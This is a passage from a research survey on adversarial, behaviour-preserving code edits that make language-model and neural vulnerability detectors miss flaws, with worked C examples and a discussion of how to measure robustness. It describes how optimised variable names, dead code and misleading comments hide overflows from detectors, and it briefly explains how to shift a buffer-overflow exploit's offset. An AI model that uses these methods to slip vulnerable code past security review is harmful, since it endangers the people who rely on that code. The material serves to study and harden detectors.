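    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The syntax tree gains a second function, and the control flow splits into two graphs connected only by a call. A detector that takes one function at a time doesn't receive that connection. `greet` no longer contains the token `strcpy`, and the helper, `copy_name`, doesn't contain the size of the buffer. Data now flows from `name` to `buf` through the helper, so an analysis limited to `greet` has to assume what the call does.

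After this edit, the program as a whole is as vulnerable as before, but neither function contains the whole flaw, and it is debatable which of them should be labelled "vulnerable". A detector given only one function may miss the flaw because it lacks the necessary information, so a miss can count as a lack of robustness only if the detector was given both.

Reordering parameters changes less of the model's input. If `copy_name` took the source before the destination, the tokens and the children of two tree nodes would change order, but the data flow would stay the same. The attacker has to reorder the arguments in every call to match. Risse and Böhme's edits include reordering parameters, moving a function's code into a separate function, and defining an additional function and calling it.

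### Why renaming and dead code dominate

Of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 25 rename variables, 12 add dead code, 10 add an unused variable and nine convert `for` loops to `while` loops. Renaming and adding dead code are common partly because they need little program analysis. Yefet and colleagues note that reordering independent statements requires closer analysis to show that the statements are independent. In `greet`, no two statements can be swapped, because `strcpy` needs the declared buffer and `printf` needs its contents. Even swapping the sides of a comparison can change behaviour, so the tool by Rath and colleagues leaves `f() < x` alone because the call to `f` might change `x`.

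Renaming and dead-code insertion also apply to almost any function, because nearly every function has a parameter or local variable to rename, and any function body has room for another statement. Other edits apply to fewer functions, since converting a loop requires a loop and negating a condition requires an `if`. Rath and colleagues could apply at least one of their loop, condition and assignment rewrites to between 31% and 63% of the vulnerable functions that their target models detected. Part of the shortfall came from functions that their tool could not parse, which would not be a problem for an attacker with the complete program.

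Finally, these edits leave the attacker many choices. A variable can have any legal name that is not already in use, and a dead branch can hold almost any valid code. A `for` loop has only a few equivalent forms, and a negated condition has no comparable room for text the attacker chooses. All the carriers that Sun and colleagues use belong to the first three families.

Adding dead code and renaming are popular edits in research, but they may not be the best choice for a real attacker. Rath and colleagues left out dead code because they assume the defender has tools that can find it, and left out renaming because it affects neither control flow nor data flow. The less common rewrites may be more useful against a graph network whose defender has such tools, even though they can be applied to fewer functions.

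### Combining edits

An attacker can apply one edit in several places, or several edits to the same function. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, divide the problem into two decisions: which sites to change, and what to put there. In the original `greet`, the two variable names are sites for a replacement, and the four gaps before, between and after its three statements are sites for an insertion. They write the edited program as

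P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

Here P is the list of the program's tokens, z has a 1 at each position to change and a 0 everywhere else, and u holds the new tokens. Each token is written as a vector with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, so the formula can multiply and add tokens. For the tokens `strcpy`, `buf` and `name`, setting z to (0, 1, 0) and putting `text` in the second position of u gives `strcpy`, `text` and `name`. When the attacker renames a variable, z is 1 at every position where that variable occurs. The attacker may change at most k sites.

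Suppose that a function has five variables and the attacker has a list of 1,000 new names. There are 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 ways to rename one variable. For two variables, there are 10 possible pairs and 1,000 × 1,000 combinations of names for each pair, which makes 10 million. In general, the number of edited programs with at most k of n variables renamed, using m candidate names, is

C(n, 1) × m + C(n, 2) × m² + … + C(n, k) × mᵏ

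where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j variables out of n. The last column of the table assumes a model that classifies 1,000 programs per second.

| Variables renamed, at most | Edited programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | about 10 million | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | about 10 billion | 116 days |
| 4 | about 5 trillion | 159 years |
| 5 | about 1,000 trillion | 32,000 years |

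The count includes programs in which two variables receive the same name, which would usually not compile or would behave differently, but excluding them lowers the total by only about 1%. Letting the attacker add one dead statement that prints one of 1,000 words, in any of four gaps, multiplies the total by 4,001 (4,000 possible insertions plus the option of adding none). The attacker can always add another dead statement, so the total has no natural limit.

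Rewrites with no freely chosen content produce far fewer possible versions. A function with five places where the attacker can choose between two equivalent forms has 2⁵ = 32 versions, including the original. Rath and colleagues started from 178 vulnerable functions and produced 1,881 variants by applying one rule at one place. They produced another 26,947 by applying two different rules, or one rule at several places. The total averages about 160 variants per function, few enough for an attacker to submit them all to the model and look only at its final answers.

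When edits are combined, one can also make another possible or undo it. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop produces a separate `i++`, which a further edit can rewrite as `i = i + 1`. Swapping the sides of a comparison twice restores the original. Rath and colleagues apply a repeated rule only in increasing order of position, which keeps their program from rewriting the same place forever.

### Refactoring, obfuscation and optimised content

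*Trustworthy Refactoring via Decomposition and Schemes* (2017) defines refactoring as program transformation that preserves behaviour. Programmers usually refactor to make code easier to read and maintain, while compilers make similar edits to make it run faster. *COSET* (2019), a benchmark for neural models of code, classes renaming variables and simplifying nested conditions as refactoring, and unrolling loops and removing dead code as compiler optimisation.

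Obfuscation also preserves behaviour but aims to make a program harder to understand. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sort 19 techniques by whether they change layout, data flow or control flow. Some are familiar, such as meaningless names and loop conversions. Others go well beyond refactoring. Virtualisation, for instance, translates code into instructions for a custom interpreter. Control-flow flattening breaks a function into steps and puts them all inside one loop. In `greet`, the two statements after the declaration of `buf` could become:

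```c
int step = 0;
while (step < 2) {
    switch (step) {
    case 0: strcpy(buf, name); step = 1; break;
    case 1: printf("Hello, %s\n", buf); step = 2; break;
    }
}
```

The calls still run in the same order, but the control-flow graph no longer has a direct path from `strcpy` to `printf`. Both calls now lead back to the loop's condition, and new data-flow edges track the variable `step`.

The same type of edit can be refactoring or obfuscation, depending on its purpose and result. Renaming `buf` to `text` is ordinary refactoring, whereas renaming it to `x7` makes the code harder to read. A detector's errors on flattened or virtualised code are weak evidence of how reliable it is in daily use, because few programmers write such code by hand and a reviewer might reject it immediately.

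Edits also differ in whether the attacker chooses their content to mislead the model. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) describes the output of an edit as a program sketch, which may contain holes. Adding a dead declaration, for example, leaves a hole for the variable's name, which the attacker can fill at random or by using the model's gradients. Some edits leave no hole, so the attacker can optimise only where to apply them.

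According to Hort and colleagues, published renaming methods replace a variable's name with a synonym, a numbered placeholder, a random string, or a name chosen to mislead the model. Numbered placeholders give each function a single renamed version, while a search for the most misleading name may compare thousands. A detector that withstands the placeholders may still fail against the search, so readers need to know how the names were chosen to interpret a claim that a model is "robust to renaming".

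## Whether the edited program still behaves the same and looks ordinary

Most experiments on these attacks assume that the edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Hort and colleagues checked this by hand for published tools and found that more than half of the edits they tried sometimes changed the program's behaviour.

Their study instead tested whether a detector becomes more accurate when it sees several edited copies of a function and combines its answers. If the edits preserve the function's behaviour, every copy has the same correct answer, so a vote might cancel out some mistakes.

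Hort and colleagues surveyed 28 publications that described 94 different edits. They kept the publications that had released code for more than one edit to C or C++ programs, which left four code repositories and 39 edits. One repository comes from the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues and another from Risse and Böhme's study of vulnerability detectors. Hort and colleagues applied each edit to functions from Devign and inspected up to 20 results, stopping if they found an error. They rejected 23 of the 39 edits for changing what a function did and kept the other 16.

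This does not mean that 59% of edited programs misbehave, because one bad result was enough to reject an edit. Some errors also arose because the tools met code that their developers had not planned for. One renaming tool did not allow for the assembly code in some Devign functions. Another edit moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop, as in this simplified example:

```c
int i;                                  // before
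for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) b[i] = 1;

for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) a[i] = 0;   // after
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) b[i] = 1;
```

After the edit, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to a variable that is not there.

Hort and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 remaining edits may still contain errors. If an edit goes wrong in 5% of functions, the chance that 20 randomly chosen results are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

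Hort and colleagues then applied the 16 edits to the 2,732 functions in Devign's test set, one edit at a time, which gave an average of 6.3 edited copies per function. They tested VulBERTa and PLBART, two transformers fine-tuned on Devign. The prediction changed in 49% of cases, from "vulnerable" to "safe" in 25% and the other way in 24%. Almost two thirds of the copies came from four edits that apply to every function and alter only spacing, comments or dead code. The 49% includes functions that the models had misjudged before the edit, and the researchers did not search for edits that mislead the models, so the figure is not an attack success rate.

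Taking a majority vote that included the edited copies lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 64.7% on the original functions to 51.4%. Labelling every function "safe" would score about 54%. The best combination averaged the two models' probabilities for the original function, without using any edited copies, and scored 62.5%, below VulBERTa alone.

### How edits go wrong in C

Many edits are correct for most functions but fail when the code contains a particular construct. Converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop, for example, can fail if the loop contains `continue`. This loop counts the letters in a name and skips the spaces:

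```c
for (i = 0; name[i] != '\0'; i++) {
    if (name[i] == ' ')
        continue;
    letters++;
}
```

A simple conversion moves `i++` to the end of the loop:

```c
i = 0;
while (name[i] != '\0') {
    if (name[i] == ' ')
        continue;
    letters++;
    i++;
}
```

`continue` jumps to `i++` in a `for` loop but to the condition in a `while` loop, so the new version skips `i++` and never moves past a space. It compiles and handles "Ada" correctly, but it runs forever on "Ada Lovelace".

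Renaming can fail when the new name already has a meaning. Suppose that a function compares its local variable `length` with a global variable `limit`, and a tool renames `length` to `limit`:

```c
if (length > limit) return;    // before
if (limit > limit) return;     // after
```

The local variable now hides the global one, and the condition is never true. The code still compiles, but the length check no longer works, so the rename may have added an overflow to a safe function. ALERT, the renaming attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), avoids this by choosing only names that do not occur in the function, since hiding a global variable does no harm if the function never mentions it. The new name can still clash with a macro, which the preprocessor replaces with other text before compilation. For instance, a standard C header defines `BUFSIZ`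 as a number, so renaming `buf` to `BUFSIZ` would produce a declaration like `char 8192[16]`, which does not compile.

Swapping operands can change the order in which things happen. Suppose that the helper `copy_name` returns 1 once it has copied the name:

```c
if (strlen(name) < 16 && copy_name(buf, name))    // before
if (copy_name(buf, name) && strlen(name) < 16)    // after
```

C evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true. The original therefore copies only names that fit, while the edited version copies each name before checking whether it fits. Both give the same result for short names, but the edited version overflows on long ones.

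CODA, an attack by Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, can turn an `if`–`else` statement into two separate `if` statements. This is safe only if the first branch cannot change the condition. The following code switches a setting on or off:

```c
if (on) on = 0; else on = 1;          // before
if (on) on = 0; if (!on) on = 1;      // after
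```

The edited version always leaves the setting on, because switching it off makes the second condition true.

Reordering a function's parameters is risky when the calls to it are not visible. Suppose `pad(char *dest, int width, int fill)` writes the value `fill` into `dest` `width` times. If a tool swaps the last two parameters, an old call such as `pad(buf, 8, 0)`, which used to write eight zeros, now writes nothing. The code still compiles because both parameters are integers. A dataset of single functions does not contain the calls, so neither the tool nor a person checking its work can tell whether they need changing.

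### Why vulnerable code is harder to check

Adding a length check to `greet` removes the flaw without failing any ordinary test, and some published edits could have the same effect. Two of the publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed add checks on a function's inputs. Another edit on their list, which comes from the authorship attack, promotes data types. Here is an example in which `n` is an `unsigned short`, a type that usually holds values up to 65,535:

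```c
unsigned short size = n + 1;    // before
unsigned int size = n + 1;      // after
char *copy = malloc(size);
```

If `n` is 65,535, the original's result wraps around to 0. The program then reserves too little memory, and copying `n` characters into it overflows it. The edited version reserves the necessary 65,536 bytes. Both versions request the same amount of memory for every smaller value of `n`, so an ordinary test would probably not detect the repair.

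An overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the result depends on the compiler and on what lies next to the buffer. Suppose `buf` occupies 16 bytes and the function's return address, which tells the processor where to continue after the function, starts 24 bytes after the beginning of `buf`. An intruder who wants to take control has to place a new address exactly 24 bytes into the input. If dead code adds an unused 8-byte variable and the compiler places it between `buf` and the return address, the return address starts 8 bytes later. The old exploit may then only crash the program, but an intruder could adapt it by adding 8 characters.

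Adding a variable can make a flaw harmless in practice. If a loop writes one byte too many and that byte lands in an unused variable, the program shows no visible error. The source code is still wrong, and another compiler may arrange the variables differently. Optimising compilers usually remove unused variables, so the effect may also depend on the build settings. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether "vulnerable" describes the source code or a particular compiled program. The first meaning makes more sense for detectors that read source code, but under that meaning a failed exploit is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

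### Ways of checking an edit

The available checks differ in how much of the program they need and in which errors they can find.

| Check | Needs | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | the function's text | missing brackets and other broken syntax | a variable renamed in only some places |
| Compiling | type definitions and headers | undeclared names and clashes with macros | the skipped `i++` or the late length check |
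| Running tests | a complete program and its tests | changed results on the tested inputs | changes on other inputs, and repaired flaws |
| Running a known exploit before and after | a complete program and an input that triggers the flaw | an edit that stops this input from triggering the flaw | changes to the rest of the program |
| Proof | a formal description of the language and the edit | cases in which the edit is not valid | errors in the tool that applies the edit |

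Running a known exploit under a tool that reports writes outside a buffer, as suggested earlier for `greet`, gives a more reliable result because the outcome depends less on what lies next to the buffer. Inputs that trigger a vulnerability are scarce because most datasets contain only isolated functions. However, Zhang and Chen checked labels with an agent that searched for such inputs in rebuilt programs. Researchers could run the inputs it found on edited copies of the same programs.

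It is feasible to prove that individual types of edit preserve behaviour, even though no algorithm can decide whether any two programs behave the same. A proof might show, for example, that renaming a local variable is safe if the new name appears nowhere in the function after the preprocessor has replaced all macros. Hort and colleagues recommend building a shared collection of edits with such proofs. For vulnerable code, the proof must also show that the edit preserves the flaw, because a proof limited to behaviour that the C standard defines would also hold for an edit that repairs an overflow.

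Sun and colleagues used a three-tier check that goes no further than compilation. The first tier applies rules specific to each carrier, such as the conditions for a valid new name described earlier. In the second tier, a parser counts syntax errors before and after the edit. Isolated functions often appear to contain errors because their type definitions are missing, so an edited function passes if it has no more errors than the original.

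For the third tier, Sun and colleagues started with 2,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul that compile on their own once a few standard headers are added. They kept the 1,434 that one of their target detectors had flagged and recompiled them after each edit. All compiled after the edits that used comments, preprocessor directives or dead branches. After renaming, 1,303 (90.9%) compiled. The other 131 failed because of clashes with names from the headers, such as `size_t` and `malloc`, and Sun and colleagues counted them as failed attacks.

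The simpler checks had missed most of these problems. Across all the functions the same detector flagged, every renamed version satisfied the first tier's rules, and 98.2% passed the parser. The compiler check also has gaps. Sun and colleagues ran the compiler in a mode that checks the code without producing a program, so they never ran the edited functions. They also suppressed its warnings about calls to undeclared functions, so the check could miss a rename that accidentally changed the name of a called function.

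Sun and colleagues say that testing whether the programs behave identically would require complete execution environments, which function-level datasets do not provide. So in the paper's title they claim only that the edits preserve syntax and compilation, although in the abstract they also call them "behavior-preserving". The title's wording fits the evidence better, especially for renaming.

### Keeping track of the flaw

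Some benchmarks test whether a model can point to the vulnerable line, so the label for that line must be updated whenever an edit moves it. In the original `greet`, the dangerous copy is on line 3. After the renaming and the added false branch in the first example, it is on line 6, and a label still pointing to line 3 would mark the harmless branch.

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) deals with this problem for programs in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The benchmark covers 42 real memory-safety vulnerabilities. Its developers turned them into 173 programs that compile, ranging from whole packages to single functions, and included repaired versions where a fix existed. They track the vulnerable lines in a way that depends on the edit:

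- Before reformatting code or inserting text, the tool puts a unique comment above each vulnerable line. The comment moves with the line, and the tool reads its new position and then deletes it.
- Edits that rewrite the syntax tree discard comments, so the tool looks for the exact text of the vulnerable line instead. If the same text occurs more than once in a file, the tool leaves that file unedited and edits the rest of the program. This happened in 29 of the 173 programs.
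- Renaming changes the text of the line, so the tool keeps a list of old and new names and checks that a line still exists at the expected place.

The tool compiles the edited program and restores the original if any step fails. For renaming, it uses Rust's official language server, which finds every reference to a name across a project. The developers applied every edit to well-tested open-source packages and confirmed that the packages' own tests still passed.

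This check is more thorough than compiling single functions, but it does not fully show that the flaws survive, because the tests covered other packages and not the vulnerable programs. Finding the vulnerable line also does not prove that an input can still trigger the flaw. For example, a length check added above `strcpy` in `greet` could remove the flaw without changing the `strcpy` line. None of the edits in *RUSTMIZAN* is meant to add such a check, so the risk is probably small.

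Inserted code can also make the labels debatable. One block in the benchmark's examples writes 128 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. The compiler always leaves this block out, so it is not a vulnerability in the finished program. According to the labels, a model is wrong to report the block, even though the code in it is faulty.

The developers tested four models from 2026 that could read files, compile the code and run commands. On the unedited programs, the models' F1 score for finding vulnerable lines averaged 21.0%. Neutral edits such as loop conversions and meaningless new names lowered the average by only 0.5 points, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.5 points and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 5.0. Names and comments that falsely suggested the code was safe lowered the average by 5.6 points. All four models did worse with these edits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell the most, from 23.2% to 12.8%.

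### Whether the edited code looks ordinary

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still look strange to a person. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters because people review code before they accept it. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects that linked the rejection of 21.7% of patches to bad names or broken coding conventions.

The ALERT attack picks new variable names that suit the surrounding code. It hides the old name, uses a pre-trained model such as CodeBERT to suggest replacements, and keeps those whose numerical representations are closest to the original's. In one example, it renamed `buffer` to `queue`. An earlier attack called MHM, which draws names at random from a large collection, renamed the same variable to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

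Yang and colleagues had four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience compare 100 short C functions with edited versions in which the changed names were highlighted. Without knowing which attack had produced each version, the participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the new names looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged 3.95. MHM's averaged much lower, though the paper gives the figure as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another. When MHM was limited to ALERT's suggested names, its ratings were only slightly lower than ALERT's, so ALERT's better scores come mainly from its list of names and not from its search.

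The study shows that people prefer ALERT's names to random ones, but not that a reviewer would overlook them, because the participants knew which names had changed and did not have to find anything suspicious. The study had only four participants and used functions of at most 200 tokens, so it is also unclear how far the ratings apply to other reviewers and longer code. Quiring and colleagues came closer to a reviewer's task by having people guess which files had been edited, although their participants were not reviewing the code for security.

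Tian and colleagues criticise dead code for making programs look unnatural, especially in large amounts. They assume that exchanging one loop type for another leaves code as natural as before, so CODA applies structural edits like this before it renames anything. The assumption is reasonable for a single loop, since programmers use both types. It is less convincing when a tool converts every loop in a file or replaces plain numbers with variables, which is another of CODA's edits. Such changes may look out of place because programmers have recognisable habits, which authorship attribution relies on.

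CODA also shows that ordinary names can mislead a model. In one example, CodeBERT recognised a sorting function with a probability of 96.5%. CODA converted the function's `for` loops into `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, which it took from a function that checks for palindromes. CodeBERT then classified the sorting function as a palindrome check with a probability of 90.9%.

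Since user studies are slow, researchers can use a language model to estimate how ordinary code looks. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of the model at each token. For a program with tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of 1/16 contributes 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 contributes 10. Code with a lower average is more predictable and, by this measure, more natural.

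A single odd name can have little effect on average cross-entropy. Suppose a function has 200 tokens averaging 2 bits each, or 400 bits in total. If a strange new name adds 10 bits where it first appears and is easy to predict after that, the average rises only from 2.00 to 2.05. Comparing the scores of individual tokens would reveal more. Cross-entropy is also a poor measure of meaning. The name `checked_length` for an unchecked length may be quite predictable, but it would mislead a reader more than a random name would.

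Names are easier to spot when an attacker optimises them without regard for readers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised strings often look unnatural, particularly as variable names, and that a style checker or a project's naming rules might flag them. They assume no such check in the success rates they report. A rule that limits the length of names or requires recognisable words would stop some of these strings with few drawbacks, but it would accept `queue` and `len`. Rules for variable names also do not apply to text in comments.

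## How robustness to edits is measured

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vulnerable functions, and a detector flags 700 of them before any edit. Researchers try two edits separately on each of the 700. The detector misses 210 after edit A, which renames a variable, and 280 after edit B, which adds a dead branch. These two groups share 90 functions, so the detector misses 210 + 280 − 90 = 400 different functions after at least one of the edits.

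These counts are enough to calculate the measures that Sun and colleagues use. In the formulas, N is the number of vulnerable functions, d the number detected on clean input, h the number that one edit hides, and u the number that at least one edit hides.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional attack success rate | h / d | A: 210 / 700 = 30%; B: 280 / 700 = 40% |
| Union success rate | u / d | 400 / 700 = 57.1% |
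| Complete resistance | (d − u) / d | 300 / 700 = 42.9% |
| Loss of recall | u / N | 400 / 1,000 = 40 points, from 70% to 30% |

The conditional rate leaves out the 300 functions that the detector misses even without edits, because an attacker doesn't need to disguise them. Dividing by all 1,000 functions would lower A's success rate to 21%, and a detector would look more robust the more flaws it missed.

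The union depends on how many functions both edits hide, as well as on each edit's success rate. If A hid only functions that B also hides, the union would be 40%. If no function were hidden by both, it would be 70%. So if a paper reports only the 30% and the 40%, complete resistance could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The union measures the threat better when an attacker can keep submitting versions until one passes. An attacker with a single attempt and no way to test it beforehand would choose B and succeed 40% of the time.

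### How averages hide changed answers

Many studies compare a model's accuracy before and after an edit. Among n test cases, let L be the number of right answers that become wrong and G the number of wrong answers that become right. For a detector with two possible answers,

accuracy drop = (L − G) / n

prediction flip rate = (L + G) / n

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and edits then make 20 of those wrong and 18 of the other 30 right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the flip rate, which is the share of all predictions that change, is 38%. The share of right answers that become wrong is 20/70, or 29%. The 49% that Hort and colleagues measured on Devign is a flip rate, so it counts changes in both directions.

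Accuracy can rise even as a model loses many right answers. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) had two language models write assertions, which are formal statements of what a hardware design must do. When Aditi replaced the names in the designs with neutral placeholders, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. The model lost 31 of its 159 right answers and gained 60 new ones, so 30.8% of its 295 answers changed between right and wrong.

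The 295 answers came from 40 designs, and answers about the same design tend to be right or wrong together, so Aditi estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole designs. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 21.6, and the interval for the flip rate runs from 23.0% to 38.9%. This is good evidence that renaming changes many answers, but it doesn't establish whether renaming raises or lowers accuracy on average.

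Averaging over several models can hide opposite effects too. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested six combinations of a language model and the software that lets it work as an agent. One rewrite raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.7% to 26.7% but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 63.3% to 30.0%. The average relative drop over the six combinations was 4.0%. Relative changes also make small differences look large when the starting score is low. Another rewrite raised GLM-5.3's success rate from 10.0% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 67%.

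Some flips may not be caused by the edit, because a language model that samples tokens at random can answer differently when it receives the same function twice. Aditi avoided this by always taking the model's most probable next token. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4o at its least random setting but had to run GPT-5-mini on its defaults, because GPT-5-mini's interface offers no such control. Submitting each unedited function several times would show how many flips to expect without an attack.

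### The average edit and the worst edit

The same average success rate can correspond to very different numbers of functions that an attacker can hide. Suppose researchers rename a variable in each of the 700 detected functions, using the same 100 new names in turn. This produces 70,000 edited programs, and the detector misses 1,400 of them, so the average success rate is 2%. If those 1,400 programs come from just 14 functions that the detector misses under every name, an attacker who tries all the names can hide 2% of the functions. If each function instead has two names that work, the same attacker can hide all 700.

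The average over edits is the right measure for ordinary programming, provided that the edits resemble those that programmers make. Risse and Böhme report the average change in a detector's score over 11 edits. If an attacker can search for an edit that works, the relevant measure is the share of functions for which at least one allowed edit does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes worst-case measures of this kind for models that write code. One of them extends the flip rate to the worst case by counting the tasks that at least one of several edited prompts turns from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

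Experiments can rarely measure the worst case, because there are too many possible edits to test. If a search finds no edit that fools the model, a better search may still find one. The result of a search also depends on chance. Sun and colleagues optimised variable names on ten sample functions and repeated the process with three different samples. The success rate averaged 80.7% against CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter vulnerability detector, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and 31.1% against Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Most of their other figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

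Complete resistance also depends on which attacks are tested. It is the share of functions that the detector still flags under every attack tested, so adding an attack can lower it but can't raise it. Suppose that a third edit hides 70 of the 700 functions, including 30 that neither A nor B hides. Complete resistance then falls from 300 / 700 (42.9%) to 270 / 700 (38.6%). If the third edit hid only functions that A or B already hides, complete resistance would stay at 42.9%.

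Sun and colleagues make this point, yet they also call complete resistance a "lower bound on the security floor". It is an upper bound for an attacker with more edits to choose from, since the true figure can only be the same or lower. A detector tested against two attacks therefore can't be ranked against one tested against five. Only a certified bound, which is a proof that no edit of a stated kind changes the answer, gives a guaranteed minimum.

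### Different ways of making the same edit

Testing one example of each kind of edit can also miss errors. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, using clone detectors, which decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. They tested 14 detectors, including CodeBERT, graph networks and prompted language models, on three datasets. BigCloneBench contains Java methods from software projects, Google Code Jam contains Java solutions to competition problems, and OJClone contains solutions in C. The researchers edited only the second program in each pair.

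Xu and colleagues' tool has 51 edits and chooses among them without querying the detector. After applying all 51 together, they ran 1,165 of the edited competition programs alongside the originals and found no difference in behaviour on 5,282 test inputs. They could only check that the edited BigCloneBench methods parsed, because the dataset lacks the surrounding code needed to run them. Excluding prompted models, 25 detector-dataset combinations had an F1 score above 90% on clean input, and 21 of these lost at least 10 points on edited input. CodeBERT's F1 score on Google Code Jam fell from 94.1% to 19.9%.

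A separate experiment compared different constructions, meaning different ways of carrying out the same kind of edit. The `for` loop that copies a name by hand can become the `while` loop shown earlier, for example, or this `do`–`while` loop:

```c
i = 0;
if (name[i] != '\0') {
    do {
        buf[i] = name[i];
        i++;
    } while (name[i] != '\0');
}
```

The added `if` is necessary because a `do`–`while` loop always runs its body once before testing the condition. Xu and colleagues compared five pairs of constructions for converting loops and conditions. They applied both constructions in each pair to the original programs, at the same places and with the same number of edits, so that only the construction differed. For each construction, they listed the code pairs that a detector misjudged only after the edits. They then divided the number of code pairs on both lists by the number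 on at least one. This overlap is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

On Google Code Jam, converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's F1 by 0.90 points, and converting them to `do-while` loops lowered it by 1.06. The losses are nearly equal, but the overlap between the two sets of new errors was only 0.38. If each conversion had caused 100 new errors, about 55 would be shared and 45 would be unique to each conversion. A test with only one of the conversions would have missed many of the errors. However, because the losses were only about one point, there were probably few new errors, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

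Other comparisons gave different results. ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees, lost 69.79 points under each of the same two conversions, and the lists of new errors were identical. Its score fell by 6.11 points when `while` loops became `for` loops and by 8.64 when they became `do`–`while` loops. Two ways of turning an `if` into a `switch` made no difference to any of the four trained detectors compared, on any dataset. A second construction is therefore sometimes redundant, but researchers have to run it to find out. The study's numbers are for clone detection and don't carry over to vulnerability detectors, but its method does, because researchers could use the union success rate to check whether a second construction hides additional flaws.

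### Why false positives matter

A robustness result needs to include the false-positive rate, the share of safe functions that the detector wrongly flags. The measures in the first table cover only vulnerable functions, so a detector that flags every function scores the same as a perfect one. Its recall is 100%, and its complete resistance is also 100% because no edit can make it miss anything. Yet it is useless because it also flags all the safe code.

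After Xu and colleagues applied all 51 edits to BigCloneBench, the clone detector ASTNN found 99.8% of the clones, up from 94.1%. But its false-positive rate was 98.6%, so it labelled almost every pair a clone. Its F1 score fell only from 95.9% to 88.6%. The published precision and recall imply that about four fifths of the test pairs were clones, and a detector that labelled every pair a clone would also score about 89% on that mix. Judged by recall alone, ASTNN improved, and judged by F1 it got only modestly worse, even though it had stopped telling clones from other pairs.

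Vulnerability detectors can have high false-positive rates even without an attack, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested detectors on 500 safe functions. CodeAstra flagged 70.0% of the safe functions and 69.1% of the vulnerable ones, so its answer carried almost no information about whether a function was vulnerable. GPT-5-mini was by far the most resistant of their six models, with a complete resistance of 56%, but it flagged 54.4% of the safe functions. Part of its resistance may come from a tendency to answer "vulnerable". StarCoder2-15B flagged 99.0% of the vulnerable functions, but Sun and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it, so its recall is impossible to interpret.

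Sun and colleagues also applied their attacks to safe functions that the models had classified correctly, and the models still classified all of them as safe. They take this as evidence that the attacks hide real flaws and don't simply scramble the model's answers. But a string that pushed the model towards "safe" regardless of the code would produce the same result. A more informative test would apply the same edits to safe functions that the model had wrongly flagged as vulnerable. If the model reclassified these as safe as often as it did the vulnerable functions, the edit would be pushing all scores towards "safe".

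When that happens, lowering the detector's threshold can recover some of the lost recall, but it also produces more false positives. Whether it helps depends on how well the scores still separate the two classes. ROC AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 50%. After all 51 edits, GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT pre-trained with data flow, kept an AUC of 96.1% on OJClone. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 there from 64.9% to 74.4%, still well below its original 99.3%. On Google Code Jam its AUC fell to 36.6%, worse than guessing, so a new threshold could not restore useful decisions. Xu and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the correct answers, which a real user would not have.

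### Testing the repaired function as well

A detector can also resist edits because it is insensitive to small changes of any kind. If it flags `greet` under every new variable name, it may be detecting the overflow, or it may be flagging any function that calls `strcpy`. Testing it on the version with a length check helps distinguish these two cases.

Risse and Böhme require that a detector's answer change when the flaw is removed. To test this, they built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 vulnerable C functions, each paired with its repaired version. A detector that gives the same answer for both versions of every function is right exactly half the time. All six detectors they had trained on ordinary data failed to tell the versions apart.

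Suppose that each of the 1,000 vulnerable functions in the worked example has a repaired version, and the detector gives these answers:

| Answer on the vulnerable version | Answer on the repaired version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | safe | 120 |
| vulnerable | vulnerable | 580 |
| safe | safe | 280 |
| safe | vulnerable | 20 |

Recall is still 70%, and accuracy over all 2,000 functions is 55%, but the detector judges both versions correctly in only 120 pairs, or 12%. It flags 580 functions both before and after the repair, so its warning for these can't depend on the flaw alone. If complete resistance to edits came mostly from these functions, it would be little evidence of how well the detector recognises vulnerabilities.

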